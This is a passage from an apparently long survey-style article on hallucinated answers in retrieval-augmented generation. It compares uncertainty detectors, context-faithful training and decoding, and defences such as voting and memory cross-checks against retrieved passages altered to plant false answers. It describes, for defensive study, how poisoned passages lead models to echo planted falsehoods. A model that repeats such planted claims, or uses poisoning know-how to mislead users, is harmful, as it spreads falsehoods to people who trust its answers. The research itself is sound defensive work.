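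uncertainty = −(1/B) × [ln P(r₁) + … + ln P(r_B)]

The score would be 0.11 if every sampled answer had a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if every one had a probability of 0.1. Semantic entropy refines this score by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "Germany" and "the German Empire". Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as writing a single answer.

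Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) found in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* that almost any passage makes a model look more certain. One of their measures roughly counts the different meanings among ten sampled answers. For Mistral 7B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, it fell from 4.18 without a passage to 1.08 with either an irrelevant passage or one containing the answer. For Llama 2 7B, it was 4.25 without a passage, 2.28 with an irrelevant one and 1.17 with one containing the answer.

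The researchers proposed five rules, or axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a passage. The last column shows how the average scores changed for Llama 2 7B.

| Answer after reading | What the passage does | Uncertainty should | Uncertainty did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Supports the answer | Fall | Fall |
| Unchanged | Contradicts the answer | Rise | Fall |
| Changed | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | Fall |
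| Changed | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | Fall |
| Unchanged | Has nothing to do with the question | Stay about the same | Mostly rise slightly |

In the fourth case, the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one that the passage contradicts, yet it becomes more certain. A hallucinated answer that the model gives after reading a good passage would often fall into this group, so low uncertainty is weak evidence that an answer is not hallucinated.

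Soudani and colleagues corrected the scores by multiplying each one by:

1.2 − (0.05 × same answer + 0.05 × support for old answer + 0.90 × support for new answer)

Each term in the brackets runs from 0 to 1, and either an entailment model or MiniCheck supplies the support scores. With MiniCheck, the correction raised how often semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones from 64% to 72% on PopQA and from 73% to 80% on TriviaQA.

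Most of the correction depends on whether the passage supports the new answer. The researchers state that their axioms assume a trustworthy passage. Suppose instead that the passage has been altered to name Taiwan, and that the model's closed-book answer is "Germany". If the support scores are exactly 0 or 1, the correction multiplies the uncertainty of "Taiwan" by 0.30, "Germany" by 1.15 and "Spain" by 1.20. It therefore makes the echo ("Taiwan") look safest and treats the override ("Germany") almost the same as the hallucinated answer ("Spain").

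### Supported answers and true answers

Even a perfect support detector would have this problem. The table shows what it would do with answers to the war question.

| Passage and answer | Supported? | True? | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact passage, "Germany" | Yes | Yes | Passes it |
| Altered passage, "Taiwan" (echo) | Yes | No | Passes it |
| Altered passage, "Germany" (override) | No | Yes | Flags it |
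| Altered passage, "Spain" (hallucinated) | No | No | Flags it |
| Altered passage, "April 6, 1917" (misreading) | No | No | Flags it |

If the goal is to judge whether an answer is true, the detector is wrong about the echo and the override. Many researchers accept this limit. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) measures how each sentence's score changes when parts of the context are removed. It deliberately tests for support rather than truth, on the grounds that a RAG system is meant to answer from its passages. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activations with and without the documents, and treats a word as better grounded if the documents influenced it more. Both tests should rate "Taiwan" as well supported, since the model is unlikely to have written it without the altered passage.

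When the passage was false in MisleadQA, the multiple-choice test described earlier, a perfect support detector would pass every answer that echoed the passage, and about 98% of the answers it flagged would be correct. That share would be lower for models that write freely and invent more answers, but the 2021 swap experiment still had about as many overrides as hallucinated answers.

Long answers can also contain many claims that are true but unsupported, even when the passages are sound. Fadeeva and colleagues found that 91.0% of the claims in one small Llama model's answers were true, but that the passages supported only 37.3%. So at least 85% of the unsupported claims were true. The prompt asked for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, so an ordinary RAG system should produce fewer unsupported claims.

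### When the checker has the wrong evidence

A detector that judges truth also depends on its evidence. In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 646 pairs of medical answers, one true and one false, that usually differ by a single word or number. In one pair, the true answer reports increased mortality in patients "with" head injuries, where the false one has "without". GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a detector couldn't tell them apart by writing style.

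The researchers asked models to label answers as true or fabricated, and changed only the evidence they gave the models. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A detector that gave every answer the same label would score 33.3, and random guessing would score about 50.

| Evidence given to the detector | GPT-4o | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct passage | 91.3 | 71.1 |
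| The top search result | 89.5 | 68.2 |
| None | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| A wrong passage | 47.2 | 35.0 |

GPT-4o and Qwen both did worse with a wrong passage than with none. (The paper's abstract contrasts 91% with 35%, but the first figure is for GPT-4o and the second is for Qwen.) Good evidence isn't enough if the detector is weak, since a standard entailment model scored only 56.6 with the correct passage. Three annotators with biomedical training reached 53.3 by majority vote, partly because the excerpts they saw sometimes lacked the sentence needed to settle the question.

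Kwok and colleagues also tried having the detector abstain when the passage shared few distinctive words with the question. They tested this on a set of cases in which half the passages were correct and half were wrong. When the detector answered only the best-matching half of the cases, its score rose from 61.0 to 74.2, and 99% of those cases had the correct passage.

The wrong passages in this experiment were about other subjects, which made them easy to filter out. A passage with one altered name shares nearly all its words with the original, so it would pass the same filter. Kwok and colleagues didn't test passages altered to agree with the false answer. Given such a passage, a detector that relies on its evidence would presumably accept the false answer and reject the true one.

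### Adding a second source

A detector needs a second source, besides the altered passage, to tell "Spain" from "Germany". It can then check separately whether the passage supports an answer and whether the second source agrees with it. Both answers fail the first check, but only "Germany" passes the second. "Taiwan" also fails the second check.

The cheapest second source is the model's own memory. Fadeeva and colleagues built FRANQ, a detector that estimates the probability that a claim is true as:

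P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

AlignScore estimates whether the passages support a claim. For unsupported claims in long answers, FRANQ removes the passages and measures the probability the model then assigns to the same words. That probability should stay high for the correct answer, "Germany", and fall for "Spain", unless the model has memorised the wrong country.

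Tests that use only unsupported claims come closest to measuring whether a detector can separate overrides from hallucinated answers, although their passages hadn't been falsified. In long answers, the closed-book probability ranked false claims as more suspect than true ones 67% of the time. AlignScore did so 48% of the time, no better than chance. For short answers, the best method measured agreement among several sampled answers, and it ranked them correctly 81% of the time.

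In another experiment, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages to include plausible false facts. They then measured how well each score picked out wrong answers to discard, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. AlignScore got −0.03, the closed-book probability 0.41 and FRANQ 0.48. For this test, they had FRANQ use the closed-book probability for supported answers too, because that worked best when passages were false. Someone running a real system wouldn't know in advance to use that setting.

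A model's memory is a poor reference for facts it never learned or learned wrongly. The GRAB-RAG check that compared passages with the model's closed-book answer had this weakness. Alansari and Luqman describe HDM-2, a detector for businesses that checks a response against both the supplied documents and common knowledge. That common knowledge also comes from a language model, so it is unlikely to help with obscure or recent facts.

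An outside reference could cover those facts, but it has to be independent of the corrupted passage. A second web page that copied the altered sentence would also support "Taiwan". Web search is also unreliable for showing that a claim is false. Fadeeva and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search label claims. About 90% of its "true" labels were right, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were, so people had to recheck every claim labeled "false" or "unverifiable".

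## Training and decoding methods that tie the answer to the passage

Besides detecting unsupported answers after the model has written them, developers can try to prevent them by making the model follow its passage more closely, either through further training or by changing how it chooses each word. If the passage is accurate, this should replace wrong answers with right ones. But if the passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan, a method that works perfectly will replace both the hallucinated answer "Spain" and the correct answer "Germany" with "Taiwan", an echo of the passage's error.

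Most researchers score these methods by how often the model gives the passage's answer, so a planted answer counts as correct. A higher score can mean fewer hallucinated answers, fewer overrides or fewer abstentions.

### Retraining on altered passages

Training on altered passages goes back to the 2021 swap experiment. Longpre and colleagues had trained their reader on search results, many of which didn't contain the answer, so the reader had learned to rely on memory. To counter this, they took the retrieved passages that did contain the answer, replaced the answer with a false one, and added these copies to the training data with the false answer as the target. The copies amounted to 25% of the original training set.

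| Questions | Memorisation ratio, before and after | Accuracy on intact passages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Natural Questions, new, familiar answers | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| Natural Questions, new, unfamiliar answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

With intact passages, retraining raised the reader's accuracy by 7.1 and 4.4 points on the two unfamiliar sets but lowered it by 6 points on the training questions, probably because memorised answers had been helping there. Some of the errors that retraining removed on the unfamiliar sets may have been hallucinated answers.

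The memorisation ratio leaves out "other" answers, which by the earlier estimate made up about 33% of responses to the training questions before retraining. If that share stayed the same, a ratio of 2.6% would mean about 65% echoes and 2% overrides, and retraining may have removed none of the hallucinated answers. If it fell to 10%, the same ratio would mean about 88% echoes and 2% overrides, and retraining would have removed most of them. Longpre and colleagues don't report which case is closer to the truth.

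### Adding passages that don't contain the answer

Training on altered passages teaches a model to copy the answer from the passage, but not what to do when the passage doesn't contain one. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues therefore also trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on empty passages and on random passages taken from other questions, with "unanswerable" as the target answer.

| Passages used in training | Planted answer, altered passages | Correct answer, intact passages | "Unanswerable", random passages |
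|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 66.8% | 79.3% | Not tested |
| Intact and altered | 79.6% | 80.7% | Not tested |
| Intact, empty and random | 69.3% | 80.8% | 27.7% |
| All four | 85.0% | 78.3% | 99.3% |

After training on all four kinds of passage, the share of answers other than the planted one fell from 33.2% to 15.0%, so at most 15.0% of answers on altered passages were hallucinated. The hallucination rate may not have changed much, since the drop could come mainly from fewer overrides. The model also did better on altered passages than on intact ones, and Neeman and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise the slightly unnatural text of the altered passages. If so, the gain might be smaller on a smoothly written falsehood.

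The results on random passages are clearer. Neeman and colleagues also trained models to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. One such model, trained without altered passages, was tested on 1,365 random passages. It should have called the passage's answer "unanswerable" every time, but it gave an answer for 879. Of these answers, 176 came from the random passage. At most 316 of the other 703 were correct, because the model's answers from memory were right for only 23% of all the questions. So at least 387 answers, or 28% of the 1,365 cases, were wrong and apparently absent from the text, although exact matching may have rejected a few correct ones. For example, the model named Naomi as the winner of the 2018 women's Royal Rumble, a wrestling match that Asuka won.

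After Neeman and colleagues added altered passages to the training, the two-answer model output "unanswerable" for 99.5% of random passages. The training removed almost all the hallucinated answers, and it couldn't have replaced them with echoes, because those passages had no planted answer to repeat. But a passage about an unrelated subject is easy to reject, and the researchers didn't test passages with only the answer removed.

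The two-answer format can also reveal a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. When a passage said that Freddie Highmore was the first person on the moon, the fully trained model gave "Freddie Highmore" as the passage's answer and "Neil Armstrong" as the answer from memory. Across all the altered passages, its memory answer matched the original answer 44.7% of the time. Sometimes the model gave the planted name for both answers, as when it named Robert Remak, instead of Sigmund Freud, as the founder of psychoanalysis.

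In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) introduced knowledge-aware fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer from the passage if it is relevant and from the model's own memory if it isn't. When the passage is irrelevant or empty, the training target is the answer the model gave without a passage before fine-tuning, right or wrong, with a label such as "(irrelevant context)". They found that using the true answer as the target in these cases made the model more likely to ignore relevant passages.

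If the closed-book answer is wrong, this method trains the model to give a hallucinated answer, though the label at least warns the user. In one example, the question was how British art survived in Normandy, but the passage was about Norman art in Britain. Other models copied "stonework or metalwork" from the passage. The model trained with this method answered "In museums (irrelevant context)", which isn't in the passage. When a passage put Roger Waters in the Rolling Stones, the same training changed the model's answer from the correct "Pink Floyd" to the wrong one in the passage.

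### Counting the other errors separately

*Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also reports echoes separately from most other errors. The researchers asked each model every question ten times without a passage, and treated the answer as known if at least seven attempts were right and as unknown if none were. They then took 1,000 questions, half known and half unknown, and paired each with four passages: the original, an altered one, a random one, and a search result without the answer.

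One version of Llama 3 8B was trained always to answer, and another to abstain when it didn't know the answer and the passage didn't contain it. The table compares both with the model without this training, which was given only an instruction to abstain in such cases and two worked examples. "Expected answer" means the planted answer in the first three rows and the correct one in the last three.

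| Situation | Method | Expected answer | Abstained | Wrongly copied from passage | Answered from memory | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer, altered passage | Instruction only | 45.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 39.0% | 1.1% |
| | Trained always to answer | 82.5% | 0% | 0.6% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| | Trained to abstain | 84.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 11.2% | 2.5% |
| Unknown answer, passage without it | Instruction only | 7.4% | 49.7% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
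| | Trained always to answer | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| | Trained to abstain | 7.0% | 59.7% | 2.7% | 16.0% | 14.6% |

With altered passages, both kinds of training nearly doubled how often the model echoed the planted answer. The additional echoes replaced abstentions and answers from memory, which were mostly correct because the model knew these facts. "Other" errors became slightly more common. On five datasets that Kim and colleagues hadn't used for training, these errors went from 3.1% to 3.4% with one kind of training and to 1.7% with the other, so there was no consistent change. The category is also only a rough measure of invented answers, because it can include a reworded planted answer.

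The choice of training mattered far more when the passage lacked the answer and the model didn't know it. A wrong answer from memory that isn't in the passage also counts as hallucinated here, so the last two columns can be added together. Their total, an upper limit on hallucinated answers, was 28% with the instruction alone, 82% after training always to answer, and 31% after training to abstain. The rise to 82% makes sense, because the researchers had rewarded that version for answering even when neither its memory nor the passage contained the answer.

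Both trained versions also copied much less irrelevant text. This improvement was misleading for the version that always answered, because it mostly replaced the copied answers with wrong answers from elsewhere.

These results matter for *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a set of 99,094 altered passages for training models to answer from the text they are given. A program made the passages by swapping names, dates and numbers for others of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953. It started from 174,640 questions in TriviaQA and SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and produced a usable item for 56.7% of them. The rest usually failed because the program didn't recognise the answer as a name, date or number.

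In an automatic check of 200 items, all from the SQuAD half, every passage contained the new name and none contained the old one. The check didn't test whether the text made sense. One published example has an actor born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and another has "Sri Lanka" as the planted answer although the printed passage still says "Maldives". The researchers haven't trained a model on the data, so its effect is unknown. Since the target is always the planted answer, a model trained only on this data wouldn't learn when to abstain.

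### Context-aware decoding

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change how it picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice, once with the passage and once without. Each run gives every possible next token a score, which the model would normally convert into a probability. The method combines the two scores:

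new score = (1 + a) × score with the passage − a × score without it

If a is 0, this is ordinary decoding. Increasing a more strongly favors tokens that the passage made more probable. Shi and colleagues used a = 1 when the passage conflicted with the model's memory and a = 0.5 for summaries.

The earlier example with three answers shows how this affects a hallucinated answer. Memory favored Germany and the passage favored Taiwan, but the model ranked Japan first because both gave it moderate support. The table treats these three as the only possible answers.

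| Decoding | Germany | Taiwan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| With the passage, a = 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| With the passage, a = 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| With the passage, a = 1 | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

With a = 1, the method exactly cancels the model's memory in this example, leaving only the support from the passage. The planted answer, Taiwan, then easily beats the hallucinated answer, Japan, so the model echoes the passage instead of hallucinating. Taiwan overtakes Japan when a is about 0.5, so a smaller a would leave Japan in first place.

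On altered passages from the 2021 swap experiment, context-aware decoding raised the share of planted answers from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. For FLAN-T5 11B, which had trained on the original questions, the share rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. Shi and colleagues counted the planted answers as correct and didn't classify the rest, so the more than 60% of LLaMA's answers that still didn't match the planted one exactly could be overrides, hallucinated answers or echoes in different words.

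### Changing the strength with the conflict

Keeping *a* fixed can do harm when the passage and the model's memory already agree. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets *a* separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the passage. The divergence is at most 1, and a larger value gives a stronger adjustment.

Llama 3 70B was tested on passages that contradicted its memory and on 500 questions whose passages agreed with it. For the second set, the answer in each passage was replaced with the one the model gave without a passage, whether or not it was true.

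| Decoding | Conflict: planted answer | Conflict: anything else | No conflict: shared answer | No conflict: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 48.4% | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| Fixed, a = 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 37.2% | 86.4% | 13.6% |

In the last column, which is the most useful for judging hallucinated answers, memory and the passage supported the same answer. Any other response was therefore an invention, a misreading or a difference in wording. The fixed adjustment raised the share of such responses from 11.8% to 36.0%, while AdaCAD barely raised it. With conflicting passages, the fixed adjustment cut "anything else" by more than half, but that column includes overrides.

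Some of the new errors came from the passage and others didn't. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, the model with a fixed a = 1 responded with sentences about people who had climbed it. In a summary of a council meeting, with a fixed a = 0.5, the method added a speech by a city manager the transcript didn't mention.

AdaCAD's milder adjustment could fail to remove a hallucinated answer. In the three-answer illustration, which uses made-up numbers, its formula gives a = 0.41, close to the average peak of 0.45 that Wang and colleagues measured on conflicting passages. At that value, Japan stays in first place, as the table above shows.

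Other methods vary the adjustment in different ways. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) proposed COIECD, which tests each possible token for signs of conflict and scores conflicting tokens differently from the rest. In Wang and colleagues' test, COIECD gave the planted answer 50.8% of the time on conflicting passages, slightly less often than ordinary decoding. *CoCoA* combines three signals, including how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty and how clearly one token leads the others.

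### What these methods do when the memory is right

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, showed that all four methods fit one formula:

new probability ∝ (probability without the passage)^(1 − t) × (probability with it)^t

Here t equals 1 + a, and ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. Ordinary decoding has t = 1. The earlier methods mostly use values above 1, which move the model further towards the passage. (The published formula for *CoCoA* allows only values up to 1, but Jiang and colleagues found that its public code uses 1.5.) If the model's memory is right and the passage is false, any value above 1 raises the planted answer's probability relative to the correct one.

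Their own method, adaptive regime routing, can also use values of t below 1, which move the model back towards its memory. At each token it compares the highest probability in the two runs. If that probability is higher in the run with the passage, t goes up, and otherwise it goes down. The size of the change again depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The table shows their results averaged over four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of 400 answers per model that exactly matched the true answer.

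| Decoding | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage false | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 3% | 82% |
| Context-aware, a = 1 | 46% | 0.4% | 39% |
| COIECD | 65% | 1% | 62% |
| AdaCAD | 77% | 2% | 77% |
| *CoCoA* | 48% | 0.8% | 45% |
| Adaptive regime routing | 83% | 22% | 85% |

When the passage was false, none of the four earlier methods got more than 3.5% of answers right with any model. Adaptive regime routing got between 16% and 33% right. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of the wrong answers were copied from the passage, but their examples suggest that many were. For example, the models answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without a passage, but "Lyon" when given a passage that said so, both under ordinary decoding and with all four earlier methods.

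More surprisingly, the other two columns show that the earlier methods did worse than ordinary decoding even when the passage was right. This is partly because answers were scored by exact match. With a = 1, Llama 3 8B correctly answered that Sudan has the most pyramids but then kept copying the passage, while Qwen2.5 7B stopped too early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Neither of these answers is hallucinated, but Mistral 7B sometimes produced strings of underscores or a copyright notice from an unrelated website. Dividing by the probability without the passage can greatly favor tokens to which the model gave almost no probability, so a strong adjustment can itself add text that came from neither the passage nor a memory of the fact.

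Moving back towards memory doesn't necessarily remove a third answer either. In the illustration, the model is more confident without the passage (0.84) than with it (0.73), so adaptive regime routing would set t = 0.59. Germany would rise to 0.42, but Japan would stay ahead at 0.56.

### When the passage should win

A model should follow the passage when its source is reliable and more recent than the model's training. In an example from Shi and colleagues, LLaMA was given an article saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that Argentina had won twice. Context-aware decoding is meant to correct such errors. A company with up-to-date manuals has a similar reason to prefer the text. Kim and colleagues assume that the passage is always factual, so their training is designed for reliable collections like this.

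Tying the answer to the passage is the wrong policy for passages from the open web, or from any collection that outsiders can edit, unless something else checks the passages. Jiang and colleagues found that comparing confidence was a better guide to which source is right than the size of the disagreement, but they acknowledge that confidence doesn't measure how reliable the source is. A fluent but false passage could also make the model confident.

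All the decoding methods also need the model's probabilities for each token, which many commercial services don't provide. The methods may make little difference to the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already repeated a single false sentence at least 98% of the time in the test described earlier. Even a reliable collection won't contain every answer, so a system that uses one still needs a model that can abstain.

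## Instructions, cross-checks and filters that make the model doubt the passage

When developers can't verify a passage, they can tell the model to be suspicious, ask it about each passage separately, compare the passages with its memory, or remove passages that look false or reduce their influence. Any of these methods can stop the model from repeating a planted answer, but it may then give a hallucinated answer instead of the correct one. Each method can also make the model doubt a true passage.

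### Telling the model to check the passage

*FutureBench* tests instructions on six models, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length. One supports the correct answer, one supports a planted answer, and one doesn't contain the answer. About half the questions concern events before the training cutoffs of five of the models, so those five could have learned the answers in training. The rest concern events after all six cutoffs. Gemini also sorted the responses into correct answers, planted answers, abstentions and "other errors". No person checked its labels, but GPT-5.1 gave the same label to 92% of a sample of 200 responses.

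Three of the instructions matter most here:

- The neutral instruction told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they disagreed.
- The checking instruction told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to treat the passage as its main basis for answering, and to abstain if the passage failed the check.
- The warning said that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that the model's own knowledge took precedence.

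The table covers the earlier events. The figures for the warning combine separate results for the questions each model could answer without a passage and those it couldn't.

| Model | Planted answer, neutral | Planted answer, checking | Planted answer, warning | Correct with true passage, neutral | Correct with true passage, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 22% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
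| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 25% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 53% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 64% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 66% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

The checking instruction made every model do worse with both true and false passages. One question asks which caucus two members of Congress, Greene and Gosar, tried to form in April 2021. Under the neutral instruction, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage was true or false. Under the checking instruction, it gave the planted answer, "Freedom First Caucus", when the passage was false, and abstained when the passage was true. As in GRAB-RAG, a fluent false passage can pass this kind of check.

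The harm seems to come from giving the passage priority, and the check may help a little. On the 902 most recent questions, an instruction that gave the passage priority without a check raised the share of planted answers to about 97% for all five models tested. With the checking instruction, the share was 1.8 points lower for o4-mini and 17.5 points lower for Llama. This comparison is approximate because the two instructions also differ in other wording.

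The warning worked much better. Across the five models, 1,758 answers were correct under the neutral instruction but changed to the planted answer under the checking instruction. The warning restored 1,605 of them (91%), with rates from 82.5% for DeepSeek to 98.9% for GPT-5.1. It changed accuracy on true passages by less than 1 percentage point.

A model can only fall back on knowledge it has, though. After the warning, the models still gave the planted answer 44–85% of the time on questions they couldn't answer without a passage. For o4-mini on the 902 recent questions, the warning lowered the share of planted answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%, and it reduced accuracy on true passages by 2.5 points. When told to answer from memory first and then compare its answer with the passage, o4-mini gave the planted answer 84.1% of the time, no better than with the neutral instruction.

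Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also found that scepticism depends on what the model knows. They told models to give their own answer if they judged the passage to be wrong. This generally helped GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, but sometimes hurt GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Their main results are F1 scores for word overlap, which don't distinguish wrong answers copied from the passage from wrong answers the model made up. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, used a second model to infer whether the evidence was meant to deceive, and passed its warning to the model being tested. This made models less inclined to believe false claims, but the researchers measured belief on a scale from 1 to 5, so their main results don't show what the models would have answered.

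### How many answers were "other errors"

The "other error" label is the closest match for hallucinated answers, although it also includes misreadings. *FutureBench* gives no overall rate for this label, but the published counts cover several groups of responses.

| Group of responses | Size | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| False passage, recent events, four models told to prefer the passage or to weigh it against their knowledge | 6,314 | 9 |
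| Planted answers on later events that six models gave up when told to check | 662 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1's displaced answers, after the warning | 552 | 4 |
| Correct answers that five models lost when told to check a true passage | 2,077 | At most 116 |

These models rarely invented an answer when a fluent passage supplied a false one. In the first group, 95% of the responses were echoes and only 0.1% were other errors. In the second group, when doubt worked on events the models knew little about, 643 of the 662 echoes became abstentions and 19 became correct answers. The "other error" label is imprecise, however. GPT-5.1 disagreed with Gemini on 10 of 50 sampled "other errors", judging seven to be correct and three to be the planted answer.

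On these later events too, the checking instruction made Claude 3.7 Sonnet less accurate with true passages. Its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.0%, mostly because it abstained, while its share of planted answers fell from 71.6% to 60.9%.

The results are very different for passages that don't contain the answer. With the neutral instruction, GPT-4.1 Mini abstained on only 27.0% of these passages about the later events and answered the other 73.0%. Without any passage, it was right only 4.8% of the time. If the uninformative passages didn't help it, about 68% of all its responses were wrong. The same calculation gives about 17% for Claude and 34–43% for the other four models.

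These estimates may be too high, since some of the passages could have hinted at the answer. The wrong answers also include names copied from the text, but none can be copies of the planted answer, because a program had checked that these passages contained neither it nor the correct answer. The estimates matter for any defence that removes a false passage, because the model may be left with passages that don't answer the question.

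### Asking about each passage separately

If a search returns several passages and only one is false, the others can outvote it. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, does this in four steps:

1. Give the model the question with one passage at a time, and let it reply "I don't know".
2. Pick out the keywords in each answer and count how many answers contain each one.
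3. Drop the keywords whose counts fall below a threshold.
4. Give the model the question and the remaining keywords, without the passages, and ask for a final answer.

Suppose a search for the enemy of the United States in the First World War returns five passages, and a keyword needs at least two votes to be kept.

| Passage | What it contains | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The true sentence | Germany |
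| 2 | The true sentence | Germany |
| 3 | The true sentence | Germany |
| 4 | The altered sentence | Taiwan |
| 5 | The date of the declaration, but no enemy | Spain |

Only "Germany" remains, with three votes. The vote removes both the echo ("Taiwan") and the hallucinated answer ("Spain") because only one passage prompted each.

The threshold has to be high enough. Xiang and colleagues use

threshold = min(α × n, β)

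where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers they set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With five answers the threshold is then 1, so nothing is dropped. The model would receive "Germany, Spain, Taiwan" in alphabetical order, with no sign that one name had three votes. With ten answers the threshold rises to 2, and the researchers normally used ten passages.

The vote fails when most of the relevant passages share the same falsehood. If three of the five passages contained the altered sentence, "Taiwan" would win. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested RobustRAG with Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions, using ten passages. RobustRAG's answers contained the planted answer 30% of the time with three false passages and 76% with five. In the same test, the rates for *ReliabilityRAG*, a later method that favours more reliable documents, were 14% and 30%.

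Voting can also select a wrong answer that the model has memorised. Suppose that one passage is true, one is altered and three don't name the enemy. If the model has memorised "Spain", it may give that answer for all three uninformative passages, and "Spain" then beats "Germany" by three votes to one. Every vote comes from the same model, so the mistakes aren't independent. Voting is therefore good at removing an invented answer that a single passage prompts, but it can reinforce one that the model gives every time.

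Questions that combine facts from several passages cause another problem, because no single passage answers them. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a set of such questions. With clean passages, RobustRAG was right 16 to 21 percentage points less often than ordinary RAG, depending on the model.

RobustRAG's main attraction is that it can offer a guarantee, most simply for a multiple-choice question decided by majority vote. If the leading answer's margin among the good passages is larger than the number of false passages, no false text can change the winner. In the example, the four good passages give "Germany" three votes and "Spain" one, so the margin is two and a single false passage can't change the result. If the model had said "I don't know" for one of the true passages, the margin would have been one, and a false passage naming Spain could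 have forced a tie. Hallucinated answers therefore weaken the guarantee even when they lose the vote.

Xiang and colleagues compared RobustRAG with ordinary RAG, using Llama 2 7B on 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with ten web passages. On clean text, RobustRAG was right 56% of the time and ordinary RAG 57%. When one of the ten passages was false, ordinary RAG was right 33% of the time and gave the planted answer 38% of the time. RobustRAG was right 55% of the time and gave the planted answer 9% of the time. For 31% of the questions, they could prove that RobustRAG's final answer would be right whatever one false passage contained. In timing tests with another model, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

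The paper reports only how often the answer was correct or the planted one. With one false passage, at least 36% of RobustRAG's answers were counted as neither. These could be abstentions, misreadings, invented answers or correct answers worded differently.

### Comparing the passages with the model's memory

Voting among passages helps little when most of them are wrong. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan et al., 2024) adds the model's memory as another source. The model first writes a short passage from memory, or a statement that it has nothing reliable to add. The system puts this passage with the retrieved ones and labels where each came from. The model then groups the passages that agree, drops irrelevant ones and drafts an answer for each group. Finally, it picks the most reliable answer based on the kind of source, how many sources agree and how thorough they are.

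The researchers had a good reason for not simply trusting one source. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real web results and found that its memory conflicted with the passages on 19.2% of questions. In these conflicts, the memory was right 47.4% of the time and the passages 52.6%, so always trusting either one would have been wrong about half the time. (The two figures add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out conflicts in which both sources were wrong.)

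If the search returns the altered war passage and the model writes that the enemy was Germany, it can compare the two claims. But if it has wrongly memorised Spain, the passage it writes adds "Spain" to the input, and later steps may treat that as evidence. The answer "Spain" would still be hallucinated, because it doesn't appear in the text the model received from outside. GRAB-RAG's memory check would usually abstain in both cases, but it also discards many correct answers. Astute RAG instead tries to decide which source is right.

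In tests by Quan and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B, Astute RAG was right 79% of the time with clean passages, compared with 80% for ordinary RAG, but took four to six times as long. Wang and colleagues score their own main tests by whether the response contains the correct answer, so those scores don't measure how often the model followed a wrong memory instead of the passage.

### Giving doubtful passages less weight

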